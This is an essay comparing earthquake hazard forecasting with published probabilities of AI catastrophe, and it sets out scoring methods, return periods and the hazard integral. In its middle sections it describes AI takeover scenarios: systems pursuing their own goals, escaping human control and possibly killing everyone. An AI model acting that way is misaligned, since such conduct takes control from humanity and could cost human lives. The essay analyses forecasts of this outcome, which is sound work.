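# Judging AI catastrophe forecasts when the catastrophe has never happened: what earthquake science offers

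## What do earthquake and AI catastrophe probabilities each claim?

Seismologists publish probabilities of ground shaking that many of the places covered have never experienced. Engineers use these figures to write building codes, and insurers use them to set premiums. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters now publish probabilities of AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI systems above a stated threshold of deaths or damage, with human extinction as the extreme case. Weather forecasters can show their skill by counting how often it rained on days when they gave rain a 30% chance, but nobody can do the same for AI catastrophe because none has happened.

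Seismologists have worked on a related problem since the late 1960s and have developed methods for calculating and testing the probabilities of rare events. Whether any of these methods apply to AI depends first on what each kind of probability means.

### The earthquake terms

Hazard is the probability that a dangerous event of at least a given strength will occur in a stated place and period. In a national hazard model for Italy, the city of L'Aquila has a 10% chance over 50 years of shaking stronger than about 0.26 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Marzocchi, Montanari and an Italian task force on natural hazards use this example in *Uncertainties in natural systems may be uncomfortable, but ignoring them would be absurd* (2026).

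Risk depends on the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and how easily they are harmed. *Your Earthquake Risk*, an American guide for the public, expresses this as hazard plus exposure plus vulnerability. Multiplying the three would be more accurate, since a fault under an uninhabited desert can have a high hazard and almost no risk. Southern California has both faults and people, and *Hazard and Risk*, by the United States Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that maps earthquake hazard, places half of the country's expected financial losses from earthquakes there.

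A prediction states that a specific event will or will not occur in a stated place and period. Earthquake Tracker's *Earthquake Prediction* gives the invented example of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake within 50 km of Los Angeles between 3 and 10 March. According to USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency does not expect that to change in the foreseeable future. A forecast gives a probability, such as a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. Marzocchi and Montanari prefer forecasts partly because scientists can supply the probability and leave officials to decide how high it must be before they act.

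Exceedance probability is the chance that shaking, or harm, passes a stated level within a stated period. Many building codes use the level of shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or roughly once in 2,500 years. The 2% covers any shaking above that level, however severe.

The last two terms concern what the forecaster does not know. The Italian model combines 11 earthquake models, each run with several settings, and every run gives its own probability that shaking at L'Aquila will exceed 0.26 g. The 10% is the average of those probabilities. Even if one run were exactly right, whether strong shaking came in the next 50 years would still be a matter of chance, and seismologists call that remaining randomness aleatory variability. The runs also give different probabilities, and the spread between them shows the epistemic uncertainty, which exists because nobody knows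 which model or setting is right. Marzocchi and Montanari add that the boundary between the two depends on the model. A better model may explain some of what a cruder one treated as chance.

### What a complete hazard statement contains

A complete hazard statement specifies an event, a threshold, a place, a period and a probability. The San Francisco forecast has all five. Removing any one of them soon makes the statement untestable or trivially true. "There will be an earthquake tomorrow at 7:45 AM" will almost certainly come true somewhere in the world, as the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* points out, but it is useless. So is the statement that a large earthquake will "eventually" strike an active fault.

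Marzocchi and Montanari ask for more than these five items. They note that a listener who is told only "15%" can't tell whether the models agreed or somebody averaged very different answers. They consider a forecast complete only if it includes every model's curve, and they accept a single curve only where the curves lie close together. The five items are enough to establish what someone has claimed, but the spread of the curves also gives some idea of how much the claimant knows.

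### Christiano's "high risk"

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on Monday 9 November 2026 (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). He told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He runs the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

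In that form the sentence gives an event and a period but no number, and a listener has to guess what would count as a takeover. Christiano filled in much of this in the lecture. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and in which anyone who tried to stop them would have as little success as a private person taking on the US military. That supplies a place, the whole planet, and a rough threshold based on control rather than a count of deaths. Christiano treated large-scale deaths as a further step, "reasonably likely" during a takeover or soon after. Seismologists similarly consider the chance of shaking first and then the harm it does, and in their vocabulary Christiano's "risk" of takeover is a hazard.

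Christiano said that "high" was hard to pin down as a probability. He put AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development and lower the figure, but even then he called the risk exceptionally high. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of AIs "taking over or disempowering humanity" looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed and took no precautions that would slow them much.

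That answer gives only an order of magnitude, so 6% or 15% would fit it about as well as 10%. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is a little more exact than the remark. In another remark from the Toronto lectures, which spread more widely, Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Gibbs (2026) built a Newsweek report around it, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Christiano's claim ranks causes of death but gives no period or probability. The most likely cause of death can have a probability well below one half, so it does not follow that AI will probably kill most of us, as the subtitle of Wells's article says.

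The chance of an AI takeover also depends on what companies and governments do next, and some of them will act on the forecast. The L'Aquila figure does not depend on people's choices, because building codes change how many people an earthquake kills but not how often the fault slips. A complete AI statement therefore needs a sixth item, the course of action it assumes. Christiano gave one for his coin-flip estimate. His plain "high risk" combines several possible courses, with weights he did not state.

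### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the days that followed. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied to Coxon that Anthropic's staff earnestly believe AI "could kill all humans", and said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

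This statement covers more of the list than the other one does. Extinction is a very sharp threshold, and it also specifies the place, since it would be worldwide. The period runs to about September 2036. The probability, however, is only a lower bound, so 11% and 80% would both satisfy it. Hubinger also didn't say what he assumed AI companies would do over the decade. He was somewhat clearer about the cause. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence, which might arise as AI systems build smarter versions of themselves.

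| Statement | Event and threshold | Place | Period | Probability | Assumed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila hazard (Marzocchi and Montanari) | Shaking above 0.26 g | L'Aquila | 50 years | 10% | None needed |
| Christiano, lecture (Wells) | AI systems in control that nobody can stop | Earth | 3 years | "High" | Not stated |
| Christiano, lecture (Wells) | The same | Earth | 3 years | About 50% | Development as fast as possible |
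| Christiano, podcast (Patel) | AIs take over or disempower humanity | Earth | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Not stated |
| Hubinger (Stanciuc) | AI kills all humans | Earth | 10 years | Above 10% | Not stated |

Both men said "10%", but one meant over a decade and Christiano meant over the coming year. The two can be compared by converting between periods as seismologists do. USGS explains that most long-term earthquake probabilities start from an average yearly rate, which scientists assume to be constant and then convert to whatever period they need. If the chance in any one year is p, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Under that assumption, 10% in a decade is slightly more than 1% a year, about a tenth of Christiano's figure for the coming year. His 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year, which is reasonably consistent with "significantly more than" 10% at full speed.

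The conversion only puts the numbers on one scale. It assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months, and Christiano himself said that much of the three-year risk lies in the later part. Hubinger and Christiano also forecast different events, since people might survive a takeover. They could therefore hold identical views and still have given these numbers.

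Other well-known estimates are even harder to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of extinction beside a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly", a phrase with no defined threshold. Axios also describes "doom", the usual word in such estimates, as a catch-all that covers both people using AI to build weapons and systems escaping human control.

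### Where the AI numbers come from

Christiano's and Hubinger's figures are personal judgments. Surveys and tournaments also collect personal judgments. In one of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and experienced forecasters ended with very different estimates. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to publishing figures of this kind. He argues that when the head of alignment science says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate, although no data, model or observation supports it. He doesn't object to warnings, only to attaching numbers to them.

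His description of the number is fair, and Hubinger partly concedes it with the words "I personally think." But Marzocchi and Montanari count degrees of belief as a legitimate kind of probability for an event that happens once, such as the outcome of an election. Their reservation is instead that testing a probability against data becomes meaningless if the probability expresses only lack of knowledge. Dropping the number would not solve that problem. Christiano warned of "high risk" without giving a number, which immediately raised the question of how high the risk was.

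A second group of figures comes from risk models that divide the path to catastrophe into stages. The *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* puts the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, counting only scenarios in which six premises all hold. This estimate still relies on judgment, and the report calls it subjective and highly unstable, but critics can dispute one premise at a time. One reader noticed that the draft also gave roughly 5% as the probability of all catastrophes from misaligned, power-seeking AI. That is a stronger claim, because it leaves almost no probability for catastrophes in which one of the six premises fails.

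The third source is the risk reports in which AI developers assess how dangerous their own models are. These reports cover only particular existing systems, so a "low" rating in one is consistent with a high probability of catastrophe over the decade, and Hubinger held both views.

### Two meanings of "never happened"

The Cascadia subduction zone, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, runs for some 1,100 km under Washington, Oregon and northern California. Its last great earthquake struck in 1700, before Seattle or Portland existed, so in that sense the event has never happened to either city. But great earthquakes have struck similar zones off Chile, Alaska and Japan within living memory, and seismologists have studied their effects. Even where a fault has no historical record of earthquakes, USGS can estimate how fast its two sides move, calculate how many years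 it takes to build up the slip for an earthquake of a given size, and convert that into a yearly rate.

No AI takeover has happened anywhere, so forecasters can't borrow a record from another place, as seismologists can. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* bases much of its argument on this lack of a record. Most risk estimates start from a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one being forecast, as an insurer starts from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. The essay rejects all three because none of them is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. It makes an exception for asteroids, because impacts are a purely physical process and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands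 of small ones to large ones that nobody has seen.

The gap is wide, but both sides describe it as a matter of degree. According to the essay, no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, and Marzocchi and Montanari accept that every natural event is in some sense unique. A seismologist who applies Japanese records to Seattle is also judging that the two regions are similar. The physics of rock and many recorded earthquakes of all sizes support that judgment. A forecaster of AI takeover has to argue for the similarity from the start and has no completed case to check the argument against.

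## Why did seismologists stop predicting individual earthquakes?

Seismologists had records of thousands of past earthquakes, and in the early 1970s many expected to predict large ones soon. By the late 1990s most had given up, because several predictions had failed in public and the one famous success looked less convincing as more became known about it.

### Haicheng and Tangshan

China began a huge monitoring programme in 1966, after destructive earthquakes at Xingtai led Premier Zhou Enlai to ask for advance warnings. Its best-known result was the prediction of the magnitude 7.3 earthquake that struck Haicheng on 4 February 1975. The earthquake destroyed or badly damaged almost 90% of the city's buildings, but much of the population had already left. The USGS, in *Earthquake Research China*, called the prediction an extraordinary achievement and said that such an earthquake might ordinarily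 have caused 100,000 casualties.

Foreign scientists could check very little of this at the time. Seismologist Susan Hough told Science Friday, in *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*, that the political situation in China kept the detailed data out of their reach. Early reports gave very few deaths, but *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) cites an official Chinese publication from 1988 that gives 1,328. In 2006, scientists who had gained access to records and witnesses put the toll at 2,041, according to *This Day in History* from That's. They found that individual scientists had made predictions but there was no official short-term prediction. A series of foreshocks, smaller earthquakes that come shortly before a larger one, triggered the evacuation.

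Less than 18 months later, on 28 July 1976, an earthquake at Tangshan killed at least 240,000 people. It had no comparable foreshocks, and nobody gave an official warning.

Foreshocks alone are a poor basis for an alarm. Max Wyss, a seismologist who defended prediction research in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (1997), wrote that 10% to 30% of large earthquakes have foreshocks, so an alarm that relied on them would miss most large earthquakes. In California, most such alarms would also be false, because only about one earthquake in twenty is followed within days by a larger one nearby.

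### Peru 1981 and New Madrid 1990

Brian Brady of the US Bureau of Mines had studied how rock fractures in mines and believed the same theory applied to whole plate boundaries. With William Spence of USGS, he predicted a series of great earthquakes off Peru in 1981, the largest above magnitude 9. The prediction made the front pages in Lima that January. An American review panel, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, heard Brady's case and found nothing in the theory or the data to support his dates, places or magnitudes. Brady then changed the dates. One USGS official complained that Brady would eventually get a hit if he were allowed to go on like this, but none of the predicted earthquakes happened.

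Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance of a large earthquake in the New Madrid zone of the central United States within two days of 3 December 1990. He reasoned that the Sun and Moon would then be pulling especially hard on the Earth's crust. His supporters said he had predicted California's 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in a talk. A working group of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council obtained a transcript and found that he had spoken only of several earthquakes around the world and perhaps a volcano, all of which could be expected in an average week. Schools in several states still closed, but no large earthquake occurred in the zone.

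Browning's 50% was formally a forecast, and a week without an earthquake doesn't prove a 50% chance wrong. A better test is to compare it with the chance implied by the region's long-term earthquake rate. A common estimate is a 25% to 40% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in 50 years. At a constant rate, that is roughly one in 10,000 for any given five days. Browning's figure was about 5,000 times as high, and his tidal theory did not come close to justifying the difference.

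### Parkfield

The failure of the Parkfield prediction is more instructive because respected seismologists made it using a serious method. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck the Parkfield stretch of the San Andreas Fault in California in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 21.8 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of USGS predicted the next one for about 1988, with 95% confidence that it would come before 1993. They assumed that this part of the fault breaks in similar earthquakes at fairly regular intervals, as steady plate motion rebuilds the strain. USGS installed many instruments there to try to record precursors, which are changes that reliably come before an earthquake.

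The predicted earthquake had not happened when the forecast window closed in 1993. It struck on 28 September 2004, at magnitude 6.0, and the instruments recorded it in great detail but detected no clear warning beforehand.

The intervals between the Parkfield earthquakes had been 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, which is less regular than the average of 21.8 years suggests. If earthquakes there strike at random, at a constant average rate of one every 21.8 years, the chance of at least one in the eight years from 1985 to the end of 1992 is 1 − e^(−8/21.8), or about 31%, compared with the roughly 95% that Bakun and Lindh had implied. Under the same model, the chance of a gap at least as long as the one from 1966 to 2004 is about 17%. The random model therefore gave what happened a much higher probability than their forecast did. But six earthquakes are too few to show that the timing at Parkfield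 is random.

In 1976 researchers warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake was imminent in Japan's Tokai region, west of Tokyo. Geller and colleagues counted both this prediction and the Parkfield one as failures. They also noted that damaging earthquakes, including Northridge in 1994 and Kobe in 1995, had meanwhile struck faults for which nobody had issued such a prediction.

### The 1997 argument

Geller and colleagues argued that a prediction must be reliable and precise enough to justify the cost of a response such as evacuating a city.

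Some seismologists argue that individual earthquakes cannot be predicted because of how they grow. Every earthquake begins as a small slip on a fault. Whether it stops there or spreads into a large one depends on fine details of stress and rock over a large volume, which nobody can measure. These seismologists cite the Gutenberg–Richter relation, the rule that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Because this pattern runs smoothly from tiny earthquakes to all but the very largest, they infer that large earthquakes are small ones that happened to keep going. If so, the Earth need not be in any special state beforehand that an instrument could detect.

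Researchers had reported thousands of earthquake precursors, from changes in well water to odd animal behaviour, but had generally identified them only after the earthquake. When a group of prediction researchers published criteria for a valid precursor and invited nominations, they received 31, and none fully met the criteria. In *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, Kagan (1997) concluded that random noise could explain the reported cases. Geller and colleagues argued that each failed attempt lowers the odds that the next will succeed, and that after a century of failures the odds were too low to justify heavy spending on precursors. They did not claim to have proved prediction impossible.

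Wyss replied that foreshocks are themselves precursors, because they are symptoms of some process leading up to the main rupture. Large earthquakes also need strain that has built up over decades or centuries, so they can't strike anywhere at any time. He cited the 1975 earthquake at Kalapana in Hawaii, which researchers had anticipated from measurements of accumulated strain. He also named several hypotheses stated clearly enough to test. In the same exchange, Richard Aceves and Stephen Park thought it was misleading to count a century of failure, because methods using geophysical instruments were only a few decades old. They believed their colleagues had been too quick both to promise predictions and to abandon experiments.

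Geller and his co-authors replied that nobody can tell a foreshock from any other small earthquake until a larger one follows. They compared earthquakes to car crashes. Speeding often comes before a crash, but very few speeding drivers crash, and the overall accident rate is much easier to estimate than the time of any one accident. They also argued that the methods Wyss listed had not done better than chance.

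The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Accumulated strain is good evidence that an earthquake is more likely on one fault than on another, and Geller and colleagues did not object to estimating such differences. One of the methods Wyss cited, known as M8, identifies regions where the probability is higher than normal, which is a forecast rather than a dated prediction of a single earthquake. On dated predictions, the sceptics have had the stronger case so far. Many studies still report precursors, but Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* that these studies rely heavily on looking back at earthquakes that had already happened.

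### Probabilities that rise and fall

Seismologists gave up yes-or-no alarms but kept the idea that the chance of an earthquake changes with time. John Vidale, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Daily Bruin (1997) that scientists could say fairly well how dangerous a fault would be over the next 20 years, even though they didn't know what to look for before an earthquake. Some long-term forecasts include the time since a fault last broke, so the probability rises slowly as strain builds up. These forecasts use the same physical idea as the Parkfield prediction but don't specify a narrow time window for the earthquake.

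Short-term forecasts change much faster. One widely used type, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model (ETAS), treats every earthquake as a possible trigger of more. In simplified form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k(Mᵢ) / (t − tᵢ + c)ᵖ

Here μ is the background rate. Each past earthquake i, of magnitude Mᵢ at time tᵢ, adds a contribution k(Mᵢ) that is larger for larger earthquakes and fades over time. The constant c is small and p is usually close to 1, so ten days after a shock its contribution is roughly a tenth of what it was after one day. Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States use models of this kind, which are most useful for aftershocks. Bayona and colleagues note that the models generally give a large earthquake a low probability on the day it strikes, unless the area is already very active.

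Japan stopped relying on prediction of the expected Tokai earthquake in 2017. Under a 1978 law, the prime minister could respond to signs of the earthquake with a warning that would stop trains and close schools. In 2017 a government panel concluded that seismologists could not predict the earthquake with the certainty such measures required. That November the Japan Meteorological Agency began instead to report when a great earthquake was more likely than usual anywhere along the Nankai Trough, the plate boundary that runs south-west from Tokai.

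On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki, at the western end of the Nankai Trough, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory for a Nankai megaquake. It based the probability on past earthquakes worldwide. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, six (about 0.4%) had been followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of about magnitude 8 or larger. The official long-term forecast for Nankai was then a 70% to 80% chance in 30 years, which at a constant rate is about 0.1% a week. The estimated probability had therefore risen roughly fourfold but was still very small. The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes and otherwise carry on as normal. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, some beaches closed, and the advisory ended after a week without a great earthquake.

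Under the 1978 system, that week would have been a false alarm. For a forecast of 0.4%, the outcome was unremarkable, because about 249 of every 250 such advisories should pass without the forecast earthquake. Testing whether 0.4% was right would take a very long series of advisories.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-known dated AI forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding work at a leading company, and the resulting systems reach superintelligence during 2027. One of its two endings is human extinction. The 2027 date is for superintelligence, so the year could pass without it and the probability of a later catastrophe could remain high. The predicted Parkfield earthquake similarly came 11 years after its window had closed.

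AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the estimates Kokotajlo has published over the years. The later rows of the table come from the group's updates, from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Date of estimate | Milestone | When Kokotajlo expected it (even odds, or better) |
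|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | By the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

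Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, as seismologists do after every large shock, but Brady's changes of date show how revision can go wrong. If only the latest version counts, a forecaster who keeps revising will eventually be right. Scoring every version for the period in which it stood solves this problem. That is hard to do here because the milestone changes along with the date, and the last three rows do not concern AGI.

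The assumed conditions changed too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its authors had explicitly assumed no such slowdown. Its forecasts now apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This is an improvement, but if governments slow AI in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

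Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded their own forecasts more openly than most forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and they explained why they preferred the lower figure. By August, with more data, the range was 70% to 90%. They also listed misses, including a prediction that China would have merged its leading AI projects by then. But they chose how to combine the results after seeing them, and in August they dropped some of the older predictions from the calculation and wondered whether they should have measured public attention to AI differently. Seismologists learned to make such choices before the data exist.

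The November revision went the other way. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think an AI that could replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The evidence is important, but it does not show that progress as a whole has overtaken *AI 2027*. It is one measure at one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

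A pace of 70% or 90% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares groups of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* may therefore have predicted faster progress than occurred and still been more accurate than most of its critics. A stricter test would compare the scenario's accuracy with that of a mechanical rule, such as extending each existing trend at its past rate.

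Nobody has kept a full count of dated AI claims that failed, but Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of about 6%, using the author's own definition because Anthropic's wording was too loose to test. The author gave the company some credit for naming a date but wanted earlier milestones to check.

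### Is a median year a prediction?

News coverage often reported that AI 2027 predicted AGI would arrive in 2027. That year was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. When AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared its median with the old mode, which made the change look larger than it was. The group complained that these were different quantities. The authors concede that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently, and the year in the scenario's title also makes the mistake more likely.

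The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. A milestone can't arrive before today, but it could take decades. In August 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project blog quoted the numbers behind about half of Kokotajlo's forecast for an AI that could replace human researchers. They were a 10% chance by April 2027, 50% by November 2028 and 90% by September 2036. The 50% date is 19 months after the 10% date, and the 90% date is almost eight years after that.

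The median of such a distribution is a summary, and missing it proves little, since a good forecaster's milestones should arrive after the median half the time. Bakun and Lindh were wrong because they had given only a few per cent probability to an earthquake after 1992, not because 1988 passed quietly. On the August numbers, the equivalent test for Kokotajlo would not come until 2036. If a forecaster publishes only the median year, readers have no such test and can only treat that year as a prediction.

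If one forecaster gave median dates for many different milestones, we could check the forecasts earlier, because about half of the milestones should arrive before their dates. Kokotajlo's successive medians for AGI can't be used this way because they all concern one event, so a single arrival date will settle them all.

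## How is the chance of shaking never felt at a site calculated?

Seismologists who had given up predicting the dates of earthquakes still had to tell engineers how strong to make a dam or a hospital. Engineers can often estimate the chance of a rare flood by extrapolating from the river's own record. *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) notes that the same approach would work for earthquakes with thousands of years of shaking measurements from one site, but nobody has such a record. Engineers instead use probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which combines separate observations of how often earthquakes happen and how strongly they shake the ground.

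The method goes back to Cornell's *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (1968). At the time, seismologists often gave engineers a single number, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking, and seldom defined it. Cornell suspected that they chose more cautious numbers for more important projects, and so made a decision about cost and safety that belonged to the engineer. He wanted engineers to have a curve showing how quickly the chance of shaking falls as the shaking gets stronger. For a site in Turkey, he calculated that raising the design intensity by about 0.7 on the Mercalli scale would halve the chance of shaking exceeding it.

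There is rarely a clear worst case to design for. In parts of the eastern United States, where nobody has identified all the active faults, the worst case would be an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or 8 directly under the building. Even that earthquake could conceivably produce stronger shaking than whatever figure the engineer chose. Engineers still call their design earthquake the MCE, but according to Baker the abbreviation now stands for "maximum considered earthquake" instead of "maximum credible earthquake".

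### From faults to a hazard curve

The analyst first lists every source of earthquakes that could cause damaging shaking at the site. Some sources are known faults. Where the faults are unknown, the analyst marks out an area and usually assumes earthquakes are equally likely anywhere inside it.

Each source then needs a yearly rate for every magnitude. This usually comes from the Gutenberg–Richter relation:

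log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Here N(m) is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude m or more. The constant a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. The usual tenfold drop with each one-unit increase in magnitude corresponds to b = 1. Cornell's Turkish data gave b = 0.644, a drop of only about 4.4 times, so large earthquakes are a bigger share of the total. The relation has no upper limit, so analysts generally cut it off at the largest earthquake they think the source can produce.

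The analyst also works out how far away the earthquakes are likely to be. If they are equally likely anywhere within 100 km of the site, only 1% will start within 10 km of it.

Seismologists next estimate the chance that an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance will shake the site harder than a chosen level. They use records of past earthquakes, and these records vary widely. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the fault recorded anything from 0.15 g to more than 1 g on one common measure of shaking. The logarithms of such readings roughly follow a bell curve, so seismologists can model them with just an average and a standard deviation for each magnitude and distance. In an old, simple model that Baker uses for teaching, shaking from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away has an even chance of exceeding 0.38 g and a 4.3% chance of exceeding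 1 g. At 30 km, the chance of exceeding 1 g is 0.08%. Cornell's own formula omitted this scatter and gave a single level of shaking for each magnitude and distance.

The hazard integral puts all this together:

λ(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(Y > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) gᵢ(r) dr dm

- λ(x) is the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds the level x.
- Σᵢ adds up the sources, numbered i.
- νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes on source i above some minimum magnitude.
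- Y is the shaking at the site, for example the peak acceleration of the ground.
- P(Y > x | m, r) is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r produces shaking above x.
- fᵢ(m) and gᵢ(r) are the probability densities of magnitude and distance for source i. Multiplying them assumes that magnitude does not depend on distance.

The double integral runs over all magnitudes and distances. Repeating the calculation for many values of x gives the hazard curve.

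The final step converts the yearly rate into a probability for a period of T years:

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

Like 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, this assumes a constant average rate, but it starts from that rate instead of a yearly probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a site has a single source that produces 0.2 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more a year, and b = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses three magnitude classes and, for each class, one average chance that shaking at the site exceeds 0.3 g.

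| Magnitude | Earthquakes a year | Chance that one exceeds 0.3 g | Times a year that shaking exceeds 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| 7 and above | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 0.2 | | 0.0037 |

The probability of such shaking over 50 years is 1 − exp(−0.0037 × 50), or about 17%. A town at this site could easily never have felt it, since the chance of a century without it is exp(−0.37), or 69%. The chance of a century without any earthquake of magnitude 7 or more is 82%.

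The largest earthquakes are 1% of the total but contribute 27% of the hazard, and their rate is the hardest of the three to check. If their true rate were twice the estimate, the 50-year probability would rise from 17% to 21%, and if they never happened, it would fall to 13%. The result at 0.3 g is fairly stable because moderate earthquakes contribute so much of the hazard.

Rare earthquakes, which have the fewest records, matter far more at stronger levels of shaking. Baker gives the example of a source 10 km away that produces earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 8. Small earthquakes contribute most of the chance of exceeding 0.2 g. But about three quarters of the chance of exceeding 1 g comes from earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 and above, which are only about 3% of the earthquakes.

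### What "once in 475 years" means

Many hazard maps show the level of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Engineers often call this the 475-year level. The number comes from running the conversion backwards:

0.10 = 1 − exp(−50λ)

λ = −ln(0.9) / 50 ≈ 0.00211 a year

1/λ ≈ 475 years

A 10% chance in 50 years corresponds to a return period of 475 years, rather than the 500 given by dividing 50 by 10%, because some 50-year periods contain more than one exceedance. The average number in 50 years is therefore 0.105, slightly more than the 10% chance of at least one. The rate of 0.0037 a year in the example corresponds to a return period of 270 years.

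A return period is the average time between occurrences of shaking above a given level, and the actual gaps vary. If the rate is constant, the chance of exceeding the 475-year level at least once in 475 years is 63%, so more than a third of 475-year periods have no such shaking. If shaking exceeded the level last year, it would be no less likely to do so again this year.

A 475-year return period is another way of writing a yearly chance of about 0.2%. It doesn't require 475 years of records, or conditions that stay the same for that long. This becomes important when the return period is longer than the site has existed.

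### Which inputs have data behind them

Small earthquakes provide most of the direct evidence about rates, because there are so many of them. Older counts are incomplete, though, because the instruments missed many small shocks. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) Training Manual* (Johnson and Pagani, 2021) also uses studies of faults and satellite positioning (GPS), which can show how fast the ground on either side of a fault is moving. A typical modern model of the shaking itself is based on thousands of recordings from dozens of earthquakes, nearly all made at other sites.

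Measurements can be wrong too. In 1998 a GPS survey suggested that the ground around Yucca Mountain in Nevada was stretching at least ten times as fast as geologists had estimated from its faults. Hazard experts doubted the result because movement that fast should have left fresh cliffs and broken slopes, and there were none. *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Stamatakos, 2017) reports that better GPS measurements in 2004 supported the geologists.

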